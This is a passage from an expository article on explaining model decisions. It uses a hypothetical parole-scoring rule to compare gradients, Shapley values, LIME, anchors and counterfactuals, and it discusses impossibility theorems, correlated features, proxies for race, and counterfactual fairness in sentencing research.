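| S = 4, L = 4, M = 1 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| S = 4, L = 12, M = 1 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
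| Evenly spread population | 4.33 on average | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.58 |

If the baseline prisoner also has a twelve-year sentence, sentence length gets an attribution of zero, as it did from the derivative. If the baseline is the population, A's disciplinary record gets a negative attribution, because three reports are fewer than average. A board could then truthfully tell A that the reports had lowered the score, although removing two of them would have led to release.

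The 0.6 for sentence length is also easy to misread. A positive attribution means that A's value for a factor, compared with the baseline's, accounts for part of the gap between their scores. It doesn't mean that raising the factor raises the score. Lengthening A's sentence by any amount leaves the score unchanged, and so does shortening it by a year.

### Local surrogates and rules

*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) uses *surrogate* broadly to mean a helper model from which an analyst derives an explanation. In LIME, the best-known local method, the analyst creates altered copies of the case, queries the black box on each, and fits a linear model to the answers, giving more weight to copies closer to the case. The original LIME first converts each factor to a yes-or-no value, while a variant called C-LIME keeps the numbers.

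Fitting a line over a range helps with models whose output changes in jumps. In the earlier tree model, the score jumps by 0.3 at five years, so its derivative is zero for a prisoner with a six-year sentence. A line fitted to sentences spread evenly between three and nine years has a slope of 0.067 per year, which at least shows that sentence length affects the score near that point.

The result depends on how far the copies spread. For A, copies spread evenly around the actual severity and number of reports give slopes of 0.55 and 0.30, the same as the derivatives. The slope for sentence length varies with the range:

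| Sentences sampled, in years | 10 to 14 | 7 to 17 | 4 to 20 | 0 to 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted slope per year | 0 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.038 |

The parole score does not rise by 0.022 or 0.038 per year at any sentence length. These values blend slopes of 0 and 0.1, as the long finite differences do at the same record.

A surrogate can also be a rule instead of a line. An *anchor* is a set of conditions that the case satisfies and under which the model nearly always gives the same decision. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, define an anchor's *coverage* as the share of the population that satisfies it, and its *precision* as the share of those people who get the same decision as the person in question. Two anchors for A, with the evenly spread population, are:

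| Parole is refused if | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| severity is at least 6, reports at least 3 and sentence at least 6 years | 22% | 100% |
| severity is at least 6 and reports at least 3 | 31% | 99.6% |

A search for the widest rule with at least 95% precision would select the second rule, which leaves out sentence length. But prisoner B satisfies that rule and was released. The rare exceptions are the people with short sentences, so a very precise rule can omit a factor whose change would have reversed the decision about A.

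### Why the methods disagree

For A's sentence, the derivative is 0, the attribution is 0.6 and a surrogate's slope might be 0.022. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, explain such disagreements by showing that eight popular methods all fit a linear model to the black box but differ in which altered records they include and how they measure the misfit. The plain gradient uses only records extremely close to the case, integrated gradients use records on the line between the case and the baseline, and SHAP uses records in which some factors take their baseline values.

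Han and colleagues also prove that no method can be best everywhere. Unless the black box is as simple as the model fitted to it, an explanation that is accurate for one set of altered records will be badly wrong for another. They tested this on neural networks, using 2,938 country-level health records and 9,871 home-equity credit applications. They altered the inputs that each method rated as least important and measured how much the output moved; less movement was better. The best method depended on the type of alteration. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients did best when the researchers replaced those inputs with zero. Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the case, did best when they added random noise.

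Han and colleagues propose, as a minimum requirement, that an explanation of a linear model should return its weights. Gradients meet this requirement for numerical factors. Integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME instead return each weight multiplied by the person's value for that factor, so a severity of 6 in the term 0.4·S yields 2.4 when the baseline is zero. The 2.4 better describes how A's score came about, but only the weight of 0.4 can be applied to another prisoner.

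### The impossibility theorem

Someone who learns that sentence length contributed +0.6 will naturally suppose that a slightly longer sentence would have scored higher. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that inferences of this kind can be no better than random guessing. To see why, keep the rest of the parole rule and replace its sentence term with either of two alternatives:

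| Sentence term | Value at 4 years | Value at 12 years | Attribution | Effect of a 13th year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parole rule, flat after ten years | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Rises by 0.075 every year | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | +0.075 |
| Rises to 1.4 at eight years, then falls by 0.1 a year | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.1 |

All three rules give A a score of 4.3 and the first baseline prisoner a score of 2.2. They also give identical attributions to all three factors. Nobody could tell from these numbers whether one more year would raise A's score, lower it or leave it unchanged.

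The theorem generalises this example, and it needs two properties of the attribution method. *Completeness* means that the attributions add up to the gap between the case's score and the average baseline score:

$$\sum_j \phi_j(x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

X is a record drawn from the baseline population, or the baseline record itself if there is only one. *Linearity* means that attributions follow sums. If a score is a sum of separate terms, one for each factor, a factor's attribution comes from its own term alone. For such a score, the two properties together leave only one possible value:

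$$\phi_j(x) = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$$

This value depends on the term's height at the case and its average height over the baseline, but not on its slope at the case. Shapley values and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.

Another assumption, *richness*, concerns the class of models that the analyst considers possible. The class must contain models that behave in the ways under study near the case and whose behavior further away can be changed independently, for instance with straight-line pieces. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but linear models fail it because their slope is the same everywhere.

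Bilodeau and colleagues then treat the use of an explanation as a hypothesis test. Suppose that under the first hypothesis a small increase in factor j raises the score, and under the second it lowers it. The analyst sees only the attributions and has to choose. Call the test's *specificity* the lowest probability of a correct choice among all models for which the first hypothesis holds, and its *sensitivity* the lowest probability among those for which the second holds. For every possible test,

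$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

An analyst who ignored the attributions and chose the second hypothesis with probability q would have a specificity of 1 − q and a sensitivity of q. These add up to 1, so no use of the attributions can improve on this guess in the worst case.

The proof works like the table. It starts with one model that rises near the case and another that falls there. It then changes each model only far from the case, until their baseline averages produce the same attribution for both. Any test then receives the same numbers from both models, so if it correctly recognises one with probability s, it is right about the other with probability 1 − s.

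Bilodeau and colleagues also apply this argument to recourse and to finding *spurious features*, inputs that a model uses but shouldn't.

### Where the gradient succeeds

The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it correctly describes the model's behaviour for small enough changes. This follows from a Taylor expansion. If the slope at the case is g and the second derivative never exceeds K in magnitude, a step of size h changes the score by g·h, with an error of at most K·h²/2. The sign of g therefore gives the right direction for any step shorter than 2|g|/K.

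For A, the gradient correctly shows that one year more or less makes no difference, which the attribution of 0.6 cannot show. But it doesn't show the effect of a sentence seven years shorter. The newer methods were supposed to fill this gap, and they do so by no longer measuring the effect of a small change, the one thing the derivative measures reliably.

### What happened with trained networks

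A worst-case theorem gives little indication of how often the problem arises, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They retrained a neural network ten times on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then compared the behavior the explanations implied with the networks' actual behavior on 20 test examples. Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to chance. Gradients and LIME sometimes did better on the tabular data, but no method did better on the images.

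Twenty examples are too few to rank the methods precisely, but chance-level results on eight datasets suggest that the theorem is relevant to models people actually train. The results also count against simply returning to gradients, which failed on images, as did the other methods.

### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then answering it by evaluating the model repeatedly. One query shows that a thirteenth year would not raise A's score.

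Questions about many possible changes take more. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether any combination of moderate changes to a record would reverse a refusal. The analyst can draw random records from the permitted range and query each one. If successful records make up a share p of the range, n draws miss all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find one with probability at least 1 − α, the analyst needs

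$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p)} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{p}\,\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

If one record in twenty would succeed, 45 queries are enough for a 90% chance of finding one that does. The number of queries needed grows quickly with the number of factors, because p shrinks. Bilodeau and colleagues give a figure of roughly 20,000 evaluations for a ten-feature example. The formula gives a similar number, 22,000, if each of the ten factors has to fall within a particular 40% of its range, which makes p equal to 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000.

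A prisoner's lawyer could not get that many answers either, but for anyone who can run the model, an exact Shapley calculation doesn't take less computation. With ten factors and a baseline population of 100 people, it requires evaluating 1,024 combinations for each person, or about 102,000 in total. The direct method is also useful when it finds nothing. After 22,000 failed queries, the analyst can say with 90% confidence that fewer than about one in 10,000 records in the range would succeed.

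### Advice that jumps

*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves a different kind of impossibility. For some continuous models, no attribution method can both offer recourse and be *robust*, two properties that people commonly want from an explanation. To offer recourse, the attributions need only point towards one good enough record whenever the person can reach such a record within some distance. To be robust, the method must never give two people very different explanations because of a tiny difference between them.

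The problem arises even in simple models. Suppose the score is x², and a person can move x by up to 2 and wants to raise the score by at least 1. Moving right works for anyone at −0.75 or above, and moving left works for anyone at 0.75 or below. The explanation must therefore point left for people below −0.75 and right for people above 0.75. If it changes gradually, it must be zero somewhere between those points. A person there gets no direction, even though moving either way would have worked.

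SmoothGrad is robust, but it returns 2x for this score, so it gives no direction to the person at x = 0. Integrated gradients can point the wrong way. If the score is a bell curve and the baseline is at the peak, everyone away from the peak gets a negative attribution. This directs people far to the right who want a lower score back over the peak.

Fokkema and colleagues illustrate the problem with a website that accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness, an example inspired by one researcher's failed attempts to get a Dutch railway card. For one rejected picture, a darker background would have been enough to get it accepted. The gradient methods gave every pixel a value of zero, and SHAP gave every pixel a barely visible negative value.

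Counterfactual explanations, by contrast, always offer recourse where it exists, but they can change abruptly when the input changes slightly, as A's nearest counterfactual does when the sentence is a year longer or shorter. Fokkema and colleagues would give priority to recourse, and they suggest reporting all the directions that work instead of a single one. They also find that the nearest counterfactual is both useful and robust if the acceptable records form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside it. Linear models meet this condition, but most models that need explaining don't.

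### What can be said for attributions

The bound on guessing is a worst-case result over a rich class of models, so it may not hold when more is known about the model. If A's lawyer knew that the sentence term never falls as sentences get longer, the lawyer could rule out the third rule in the table. An attribution of 0.6 would then prove that a four-year sentence would have scored lower than A's, but it still wouldn't show how a thirteenth year would change the score. Some lenders impose this kind of condition on their models, and attributions from those models deserve more trust than attributions from an unrestricted network.

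A second defence is that the theorem tests attributions on a task they weren't designed for. Shapley values divide the gap between two scores among the factors. If the question is why A scored 2.1 points more than the baseline prisoner, the answer of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5 is correct, and the derivatives at A cannot give it. Fernández-Loría and colleagues made a similar allowance when they found that SHAP could not explain decisions. This defence works if the letter to A names the baseline prisoner and doesn't present the numbers as advice. Even then, the equal split of the interaction is a convention that no experiment on the model could show to be right.

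The most general recent result offers defenders less comfort. *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, complained that the guarantees for such methods hold only in settings too simple to need them. Günther and colleagues turned that complaint into mathematics. They start with all the models that the recipient considers possible and that give the observed score for the case. An explanation is *informative* if ruling out the models that contradict it leaves a less complex set, where complexity means how well the models in the set can fit random labels. Whether an explanation passes depends on what the recipient already knows:

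| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | a function with limited slopes that change at a limited rate |
| Nearest counterfactual | any differentiable function | a function that changes at a limited rate |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |

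The result for SHAP is surprising because SHAP uses the model's behaviour across the whole population. The proof works because a case's SHAP values depend only on the average score and on the scores of records that share at least one factor value with the case. A deep enough tree can fit any finite sample of other people without changing either.

This standard is demanding, because a gradient can show A exactly what a small change would do and still count as uninformative if it gives almost no information about anyone else. Nearly every popular method has this problem, as the look-alike rule does. Günther and colleagues propose that developers also supply information such as a distance within which the explanation is guaranteed to change only slowly. It would help A to know, for example, that the slope for sentence length stays at zero down to ten years.

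Tests from 2026 are mixed. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) compared explanations of a small language model's decisions on 100 texts. Removing the words that LIME and SHAP ranked highest lowered the model's confidence more than removing random words or the words ranked highest by deleting one at a time. The advantage over single deletions makes sense because LIME and SHAP remove words in combination and can pick up interactions. But both methods work by removing words, so by Han and colleagues' argument the test favours them. Replacing words with a mask marker instead of removing them reduced SHAP's result on one task from 0.658 to 0.584, although LIME and SHAP still did best.

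*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attributions with the effects of directly changing a model's internal features, which the researchers had extracted with a second network called a sparse autoencoder. Most of the apparent links between attributions and real effects were no longer significant after statistical correction. SHAP still indicated, to some extent, whether a feature pushed the output up or down in a single case, but averaging over cases removed this information. The attributions also recovered a signal of positive or negative sentiment that the researchers had inserted, well above chance, but failed to locate deletions. Different attribution methods often agreed with one another but not with the measured effects, so an auditor who gets the same ranking from two methods still has to change the factor and measure the effect.

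## What if the factors depend on one another or stand in for something else?

A partial derivative holds every other factor fixed, but in real life a more serious offence usually brings a longer sentence. Suppose courts add 1.5 years for each point of severity. If prisoner B's offence had been one point more serious, B's record would have differed in two places, and both affect the score. The *total derivative* adds the two effects:

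$$\frac{dr}{dS} = \frac{\partial r}{\partial S} + \frac{\partial r}{\partial L}\cdot\frac{dL}{dS} = 0.55 + 0.1 \times 1.5 = 0.70$$

The partial derivative, 0.55, describes how the model treats its inputs. It is the change in the score if a clerk types 7 instead of 6 for severity and leaves the rest of the form unchanged. The total derivative, 0.70, describes how B's score would have changed if B had committed a different offence. For prisoner A, both derivatives are 0.55 because A's sentence is past the cap.

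The difference can change a decision. A prisoner with a severity of 5, a five-year sentence and three reports scores 3.25. Raising only the severity to 6 gives 3.8, and the board would still grant parole. If the sentence also rises to 6.5 years, as a court would have set it, the score is 3.95 and the board would refuse.

A lawyer needs the partial derivative if the prison mistyped the severity of the offence, because that error didn't affect the sentence. If the court overrated the severity, the sentence is also too long, so the lawyer needs the total derivative.

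Querying the model can reveal the 0.55 but not the 1.5, which is a fact about courts. The 1.5 also has to be the causal effect of severity on sentence length. People who commit serious offences may have longer criminal records, which also lengthen sentences, so a comparison of prisoners could show 1.5 years per point even if severity itself added less.

Lengthening a sentence doesn't make the offence worse, so the total derivative for sentence length is still 0.1 at B. But prisoners with longer sentences have usually committed worse offences. If severity alone determined the sentence, each extra year would go with two thirds of a point of severity. Among prisoners with records near B's, the score would then rise by 0.1 + 0.55 × 2/3, or about 0.47, for each extra year. Treating that 0.47 as the effect of lengthening a sentence by a year would overstate the effect by a factor of almost five.

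### Records that no real person has

Changing one factor alone can also produce a record that doesn't occur in practice, such as a twelve-year sentence for an offence of severity 2. The parole rule's formula covers such records, but a model trained on past cases has to extrapolate to them.

Suppose that in the training data every prisoner served exactly 1.5 years per point of severity. One model refuses parole when severity is 6 or more, and another refuses it when the sentence is nine years or more. They agree on every prisoner in the data, so the data favours neither. Yet when queried about a prisoner with severity 2 and a twelve-year sentence, the first model grants parole and the second refuses it. This difference between the models is real, but it has not affected any actual prisoner. It would start to matter if a new law imposed long sentences for minor offences.

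*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) shows how dependence between factors misleads analysts who measure a factor's importance by shuffling its values among the records. If a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy makes the analyst evaluate the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. In one simulation, the outcome depended on only the first of two factors, which had a correlation of 0.9. Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 200 such records. The forest's output depended on the first factor where there were data, but on both factors where one was high and the other low, a combination absent from the records.

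This happens because a tree predicts the average outcome of the training records in a leaf, and a leaf that covers an empty corner contains only records from a neighbouring region. In some trees those records come from the region where both factors are high, and in others from the region where both are low. Moving a record into the corner by changing only the irrelevant factor can therefore change the prediction considerably.

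A second simulation had ten factors with known weights. When two were strongly correlated, random forests and neural networks ranked them above three others with the same weight, and often above one with a larger weight. Linear models ranked the factors correctly. Hooker and Mentch conclude that this misranking occurs only when correlated factors are combined with a flexible model, which they describe as very common.

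Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, find the same flaw in SHAP and several other methods, which can alter records into impossible combinations, such as a child who is retired. One of their remedies is to change only the part of a factor that the other factors don't predict. For sentence length, the analyst first converts each factor to a standard scale based on ranks, so that no shuffled value can fall outside the range in the data. The analyst then predicts each prisoner's sentence from the other factors, shuffles the prediction errors among prisoners and adds them back to the predictions.

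This keeps the records realistic, but it measures only the importance of information that sentence length alone carries. If severity almost determines sentence length, shuffling barely changes the values, so sentence length will look unimportant even in a model that relies on it heavily.

Another of their remedies is to take short steps from real records and average the results. This is close to the finite differences a lawyer would compute for A or B, which counts in favour of derivatives.

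### Changing factors independently or conditioning on them

Shapley values raise the same problem. With a population as the baseline, there are two ways to average over the factors outside a set T. The Shapley values given so far use the marginal one:

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(T) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_T, X_{\bar T})\bigr] \qquad\qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(T) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_T = x_T\bigr]$$

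The bar marks the factors outside T. If T contains only A's severity of 6, the marginal version combines it with the sentences and reports of all prisoners. The conditional version uses only prisoners who also have a severity of 6. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the two agree only when the factors are independent.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the marginal version. Their argument separates a person's real characteristics from the numbers that someone enters into the program. In the world, severity may influence sentence length, or some third thing may influence both. Inside the program, only the entered numbers determine the output. To find the effect of an entry, the analyst should therefore set it by hand and leave the other entries distributed as they were, just as a clerk could type any severity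 without altering a single sentence. In the notation of causal inference, where "do" marks a value that someone sets instead of observing,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid do(X_T = x_T)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_T, X_{\bar T})\bigr]$$

The right-hand side is the marginal version. The argument is attractive partly because it requires no knowledge of how severity and sentences are related in real life.

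When inputs depend on one another, conditional Shapley values can wrongly credit an input that the model ignores. Suppose a model has two yes-or-no inputs and returns the first, but the two are always equal in the population. For a person with a 1 in both, the output exceeds the average by 0.5. Marginal Shapley values attribute all of this difference to the first input. Conditional values attribute 0.25 to each, because learning the second input reveals the first.

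The original SHAP paper proposed the conditional version in theory, but its software used the marginal version as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues say that the marginal version was the right one and that attempts to improve it were a mistake.

The main objection to the marginal version is that it evaluates the model on combinations of values that may never occur, whereas conditioning uses only combinations that do. Janzing and colleagues' experiments don't settle this. They used linear models and took the correct attribution to be a factor's weight times its distance from the average, which is what the marginal version computes by definition.

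Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model of loan defaults and let each applicant replace factors with average values, starting with the one that had the highest attribution. The predicted risk fell much faster when applicants followed the ranking from marginal values. That was nearly guaranteed, since in a linear model the marginal value is exactly the change from such a replacement. In a more informative test, they simulated patients' responses to a drug from the activity of 40 genes out of 1,000, and conditional values identified more of the 40. Conditional values therefore suit a biologist, who wants to find the genes that matter and not whichever of several correlated genes a model happened to pick, while marginal values suit a refused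 loan applicant, who wants to understand the lender's model.

Conditioning can mislead even when the goal is to learn about the world. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. Blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus some noise. After 60 grams, a reading of 129 is halfway between the values expected with and without diabetes. After 110 grams, 129 is the value expected for a healthy patient. Given the same reading, diabetes is therefore less likely after a bigger breakfast, and conditional Shapley values show carbohydrates lowering the risk, although one breakfast doesn't affect whether someone has diabetes.

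Martin and Haufe propose treating the other factors as if someone had set them, using a diagram of what causes what. This removes the false association, but somebody has to supply the diagram. Conditioning avoids impossible records but mixes up causes and clues, and more data of the same kind won't separate them.

### Factors that stand in for others

A *proxy* is a factor that carries information about another factor that the model isn't given. Suppose the parole board adds 0.5 to the score of anyone whose home address is in certain postcodes. Take 200 prisoners with B's record, 100 from each of two racial groups. They would all score 3.7 and get parole without the new term, but those from the listed postcodes now score 4.2.

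| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoners with B's record | 100 | 100 |
| Home in a listed postcode | 80 | 20 |
| Average score | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Parole refused | 80 | 20 |

The board refuses four times as many prisoners from one racial group as from the other. But the form has no box for race, so the model has no derivative with respect to race, and the test that Doshi-Velez and colleagues proposed for loans would find no effect of race.

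Conditional Shapley values can give credit to a factor the model does not use if it correlates with factors the model does use. Chen and colleagues trained a model that used four factors, including waist size but not body mass index, to predict deaths. Conditional Shapley values gave some of the credit to body mass index, which correlates with those factors. Chen and colleagues suggest using this effect to detect hidden dependence on a sensitive characteristic, but acknowledge that simpler checks, such as correlations, can also find proxies.

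The parole example shows why the simpler checks may be better. With the 200 prisoners as the population, conditional values give race +0.075 points for every member of group 1, including the twenty who live outside the listed postcodes and got no added points from the board. The 0.075 reflects the correlation between race and postcode, but it is wrong as an account of any one prisoner's score. Comparing refusals across the groups shows the problem more directly, if someone has recorded each prisoner's race.

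A difference between groups doesn't by itself prove that the postcode is only a substitute for race. The board could reply that prisoners from those postcodes reoffend more often. One way to check is to see whether the postcode still predicts reoffending among prisoners of the same race. If it does, it carries some information that race doesn't. If it doesn't, the board is in effect using race. Deleting the postcode may not be enough to fix this, because a school or a former employer can carry much of the same information.

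### The choice of what to hold fixed

The board refuses both groups at the same rate among prisoners from the same postcodes, but the gap in refusal rates is 60 percentage points among all prisoners with B's record. Both comparisons use correct figures and differ only in whether the analyst holds the postcode fixed.

Researchers who study racial discrimination by human judges have argued about a similar choice for years. In American federal courts, sentencing starts from a base level for the offence. Adjustments, such as a reduction for a minor role or an increase for obstructing justice, then lead to a presumptive sentence. As Pina-Sánchez, Hamilton and Tennant recount in *Estimating Discrimination in Sentencing*, econometricians prefer to compare defendants with the same base level, while criminologists prefer to compare those with the same presumptive sentence.

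The adjustments reflect real legal differences, and an analyst who ignores them may mistake a justified difference for discrimination. But judges have discretion over the adjustments. If a judge is more willing to believe that a white defendant played a minor role, the presumptive sentence already reflects that prejudice, and holding it fixed leaves some of the discrimination out of the estimate.

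Pina-Sánchez and colleagues measured how much such choices matter in 72,943 federal drug-trafficking cases. They first estimated sentence lengths using only facts that officials can't easily influence, such as the type of drug, and then added five controls that involve discretion or local practice: the final offence level, the final criminal-history category, detention before trial, a reduction for helping the prosecution, and the court district. Adding these controls is a broader change than replacing the base level with the presumptive sentence, but it raises the same problem.

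| Sentence compared with white defendants | Without the five controls | With all five | Range over combinations of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic defendants | 11% shorter | 5% longer | 18% shorter to 18% longer |
| Black defendants | 9% longer | 6% longer | 4% to 12% longer |

The range covers the middle 95% of the estimates from 31 combinations. For Hispanic defendants, even the direction of the result depends on the choice of controls, and Pina-Sánchez and colleagues say that nobody knows which estimate is right. For Black defendants, the direction is the same under every reasonable choice. The researchers would read this as evidence of direct discrimination, provided that Black defendants didn't deal in larger quantities or cause more injuries, which the data didn't record. Reporting the whole range is more informative than defending one set of controls, because it shows which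 conclusions don't depend on the disputed choice.

The same difficulty affects the parole rule. Wandall (2014), in *Empirical Descriptions of Criminal Sentencing Decision-Making*, argues that police, prosecutors and courts construct the severity of an offence as they handle the case. Suppose the court rated A's offence at 6 but would have rated it at 5 if A had belonged to another racial group. The parole rule treats A like any other prisoner with a severity of 6, so no query that holds severity fixed will reveal an effect of race, even though A would have been released with a severity of 5.

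### Would someone of another race have got the same decision?

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned this question into a definition. A decision is fair to a person if it is the same in the actual world and in a counterfactual world where the person belonged to a different demographic group. For a prediction Ŷ, the condition is

$$P\bigl(\hat Y_{A \leftarrow a}(U) = y \mid X = x, A = a\bigr) = P\bigl(\hat Y_{A \leftarrow a'}(U) = y \mid X = x, A = a\bigr)$$

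for every outcome y and every other group a′. A is the person's group (not prisoner A), X is the rest of the record, and U stands for background circumstances that the group doesn't affect. To check the condition, an analyst needs a causal model. The analyst infers U from the record, switches the group, recalculates everything that the group influences, and runs the predictor on the result.

Counterfactual fairness requires the total effect of race to be zero, which is much stricter than leaving race off the form. Leaving it off only guarantees that the partial effect is zero. If race influences where people live, the postcode rule fails the stricter condition because race still affects its decisions through postcode.

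Kusner and colleagues demonstrated the idea by predicting law students' first-year grades, a task that Wachter and colleagues also used. The data cover 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, according to *Contrastive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019). In Kusner's causal model, race and sex can influence earlier grades, the entrance exam score and first-year grades. One way to build a fair predictor is to give it only the part of each score that race and sex don't explain. For example, if the estimated average effect of race on the exam were three points, a student with 33 from the lower-scoring group would count the same as one with 36 from the other. The fairness guarantee therefore depends on how accurate the estimated effects are, and *Contrastive Fairness* notes that it rests on strong assumptions.

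The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu reject the approach on more fundamental grounds. A causal model draws an arrow from race to postcode, treating living in a segregated, heavily policed neighbourhood as an effect of race. They argue that such social facts are part of what it is to belong to a racial group in a particular society, just as moving diagonally is part of being a bishop in chess rather than an effect of it. If so, nobody can change a person's race and hold the rest of the person constant, even in imagination. Deciding whether a practice discriminates then requires a judgement about what the category means and what people are owed, and comparing worlds in which the person's race differs can't supply that judgement.

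Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) make the related point in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* that an analyst must choose which counterfactual worlds to consider, and what makes one close to ours, before applying the definition. For prisoner B, the analyst might change the race that the prison recorded, the race that the police perceived at the arrest, or the race into which B was born. The first change would not affect the parole score. The second could alter the charge, the severity and the sentence. Under the third, B might have grown up in another town and never been arrested, so there would be no parole decision to compare.

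*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) offers one defence of causal models, which is that they make the assumptions behind a notion of fairness explicit. That is true, and it lets a critic dispute a specific assumption, such as the arrow from race to postcode. But it doesn't help against someone who thinks that no arrow belongs there.

A better reply is to treat the judge's attitude, rather than the defendant's race, as the cause. Pina-Sánchez and colleagues define discrimination as the effect of a judge's attitude towards one group compared with another. This requires imagining only a judge with a different attitude. Attitudes are hard to observe, so in practice the researchers still have to compare defendants by race. With a computer model, an examiner can simply edit the race entry and run the program again. Kohler-Hausmann and Hu's objection has little force there because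 nobody claims to have changed a person. However, the edit misses the postcode rule entirely.

*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) keeps a person's race fixed and looks for different starting circumstances that would have led to the wanted outcome, then compares those opportunities between people. It tests this method on the law-school data with four predictors, one of which meets the older definition of counterfactual fairness. None of the four passed when the circumstances that could vary included the exam score itself.

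## What has probing of real decision systems found?

Anyone who can enter any record into a model and see the result can answer most questions about the factors it relies on. Companies that sell decision systems to courts and banks seldom allow this. Researchers have therefore studied models they trained themselves, the scores a commercial system gave real defendants, and language models, which the public can query freely.

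### Replacing a factor at random

In 2016, Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, built a measure of reliance from random counterfactual queries. They take a person's record, replace one factor with a value drawn at random from the population, leave the other factors alone, and ask how often the decision changes:

$$\iota_j(x) = \Pr\bigl[c(x_1, \dots, U_j, \dots, x_p) \neq c(x)\bigr]$$

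Here c(x) is the decision for record x, and U_j is the random value. They call ι the *quantitative input influence* of factor j on that person's decision. For prisoner A and the evenly spread population of the earlier sections, the parole rule gives these values:

| Factor replaced | Values that would release A | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | below about 5.27 | 0.47 |
| Sentence length | below 6 years | 0.30 |
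| Reports | below about 1.67 | 0.17 |

The flat region around A's twelve-year sentence doesn't hide the influence of sentence length here, because three in ten randomly drawn sentences are shorter than six years. But the measured influence depends on the population, and it would be zero in a prison where nobody served less than six years.

The same idea works for groups. Datta and colleagues imagine a moving company whose hiring model accepts 20% of women. If an analyst replaces every woman's recorded gender with a random one and the rate stays at 20%, the model isn't using gender. If the rate rises when the analyst instead randomizes the women's recorded weight-lifting ability, the model is using weight-lifting ability.

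A decision may change only when two factors change together, as in A's record. Datta and colleagues found that such cases are common. They trained a classifier on American census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and examined 19,537 people. For more than half of them, no single factor influenced the outcome.

To measure *joint influence*, the analyst replaces a set of factors together, taking all the new values from the same random person. The result can be smaller than the influence of one factor in the set. If the analyst replaces only A's sentence, A is released with probability 0.30. Replacing both the sentence and the reports lowers this to 0.25, because a random prisoner has five reports on average and A has only three. The *marginal influence* of reports, once the sentence is random, is therefore −0.05. Datta and colleagues use the Shapley formula to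 average such marginal influences over all possible sets and produce a report for one person.

One of these reports concerns "Mr. X", a 23-year-old man from Vietnam who works in a skilled trade and left school in the eleventh grade. The classifier put him in the low-income group although he had capital gains of more than $14,000, and only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 have low incomes. His report gives the most weight to his marital status, his position in the household and his education, although he might well have suspected that his ethnicity or country of origin was to blame. A second classifier predicted that "Mr. Z" had a history of arrests, although he had never used drugs or smoked. The most influential factors were his race, year of birth and gender, so a suspicion like Mr. X's would have been right in his case.

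Datta and colleagues also compared influence with ordinary statistical association. They trained each type of model twice, with and without gender among the inputs. These are the results for logistic models:

| Prediction | Gender among the inputs | Correlation of output with gender | Influence of gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | yes | 0.218 | 0.036 |
| Income | no | 0.215 | 0 |
| Arrests | yes | 0.265 | 0.135 |
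| Arrests | no | 0.253 | 0 |

Removing gender from the model's inputs barely changes the correlation, so an auditor couldn't use the correlation to tell whether gender is an input. The zeros are true by construction, since a model can't respond to an input it doesn't receive. The remaining correlation comes from proxies for gender.

These results are weak evidence about real institutions. Datta and colleagues trained the classifiers themselves and describe them as hypothetical examples, so Mr. Z's report provides no information about any police force. They also had complete control of the inputs and a dataset to draw replacements from, which an outsider rarely has.

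### COMPAS and the lower edge of its scores

COMPAS is a commercial questionnaire and scoring system that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its developer, Northpointe, now trades as equivant and keeps the formula secret. COMPAS computes one raw score for general reoffending and another for violent reoffending, then converts each to a scale from 1 to 10.

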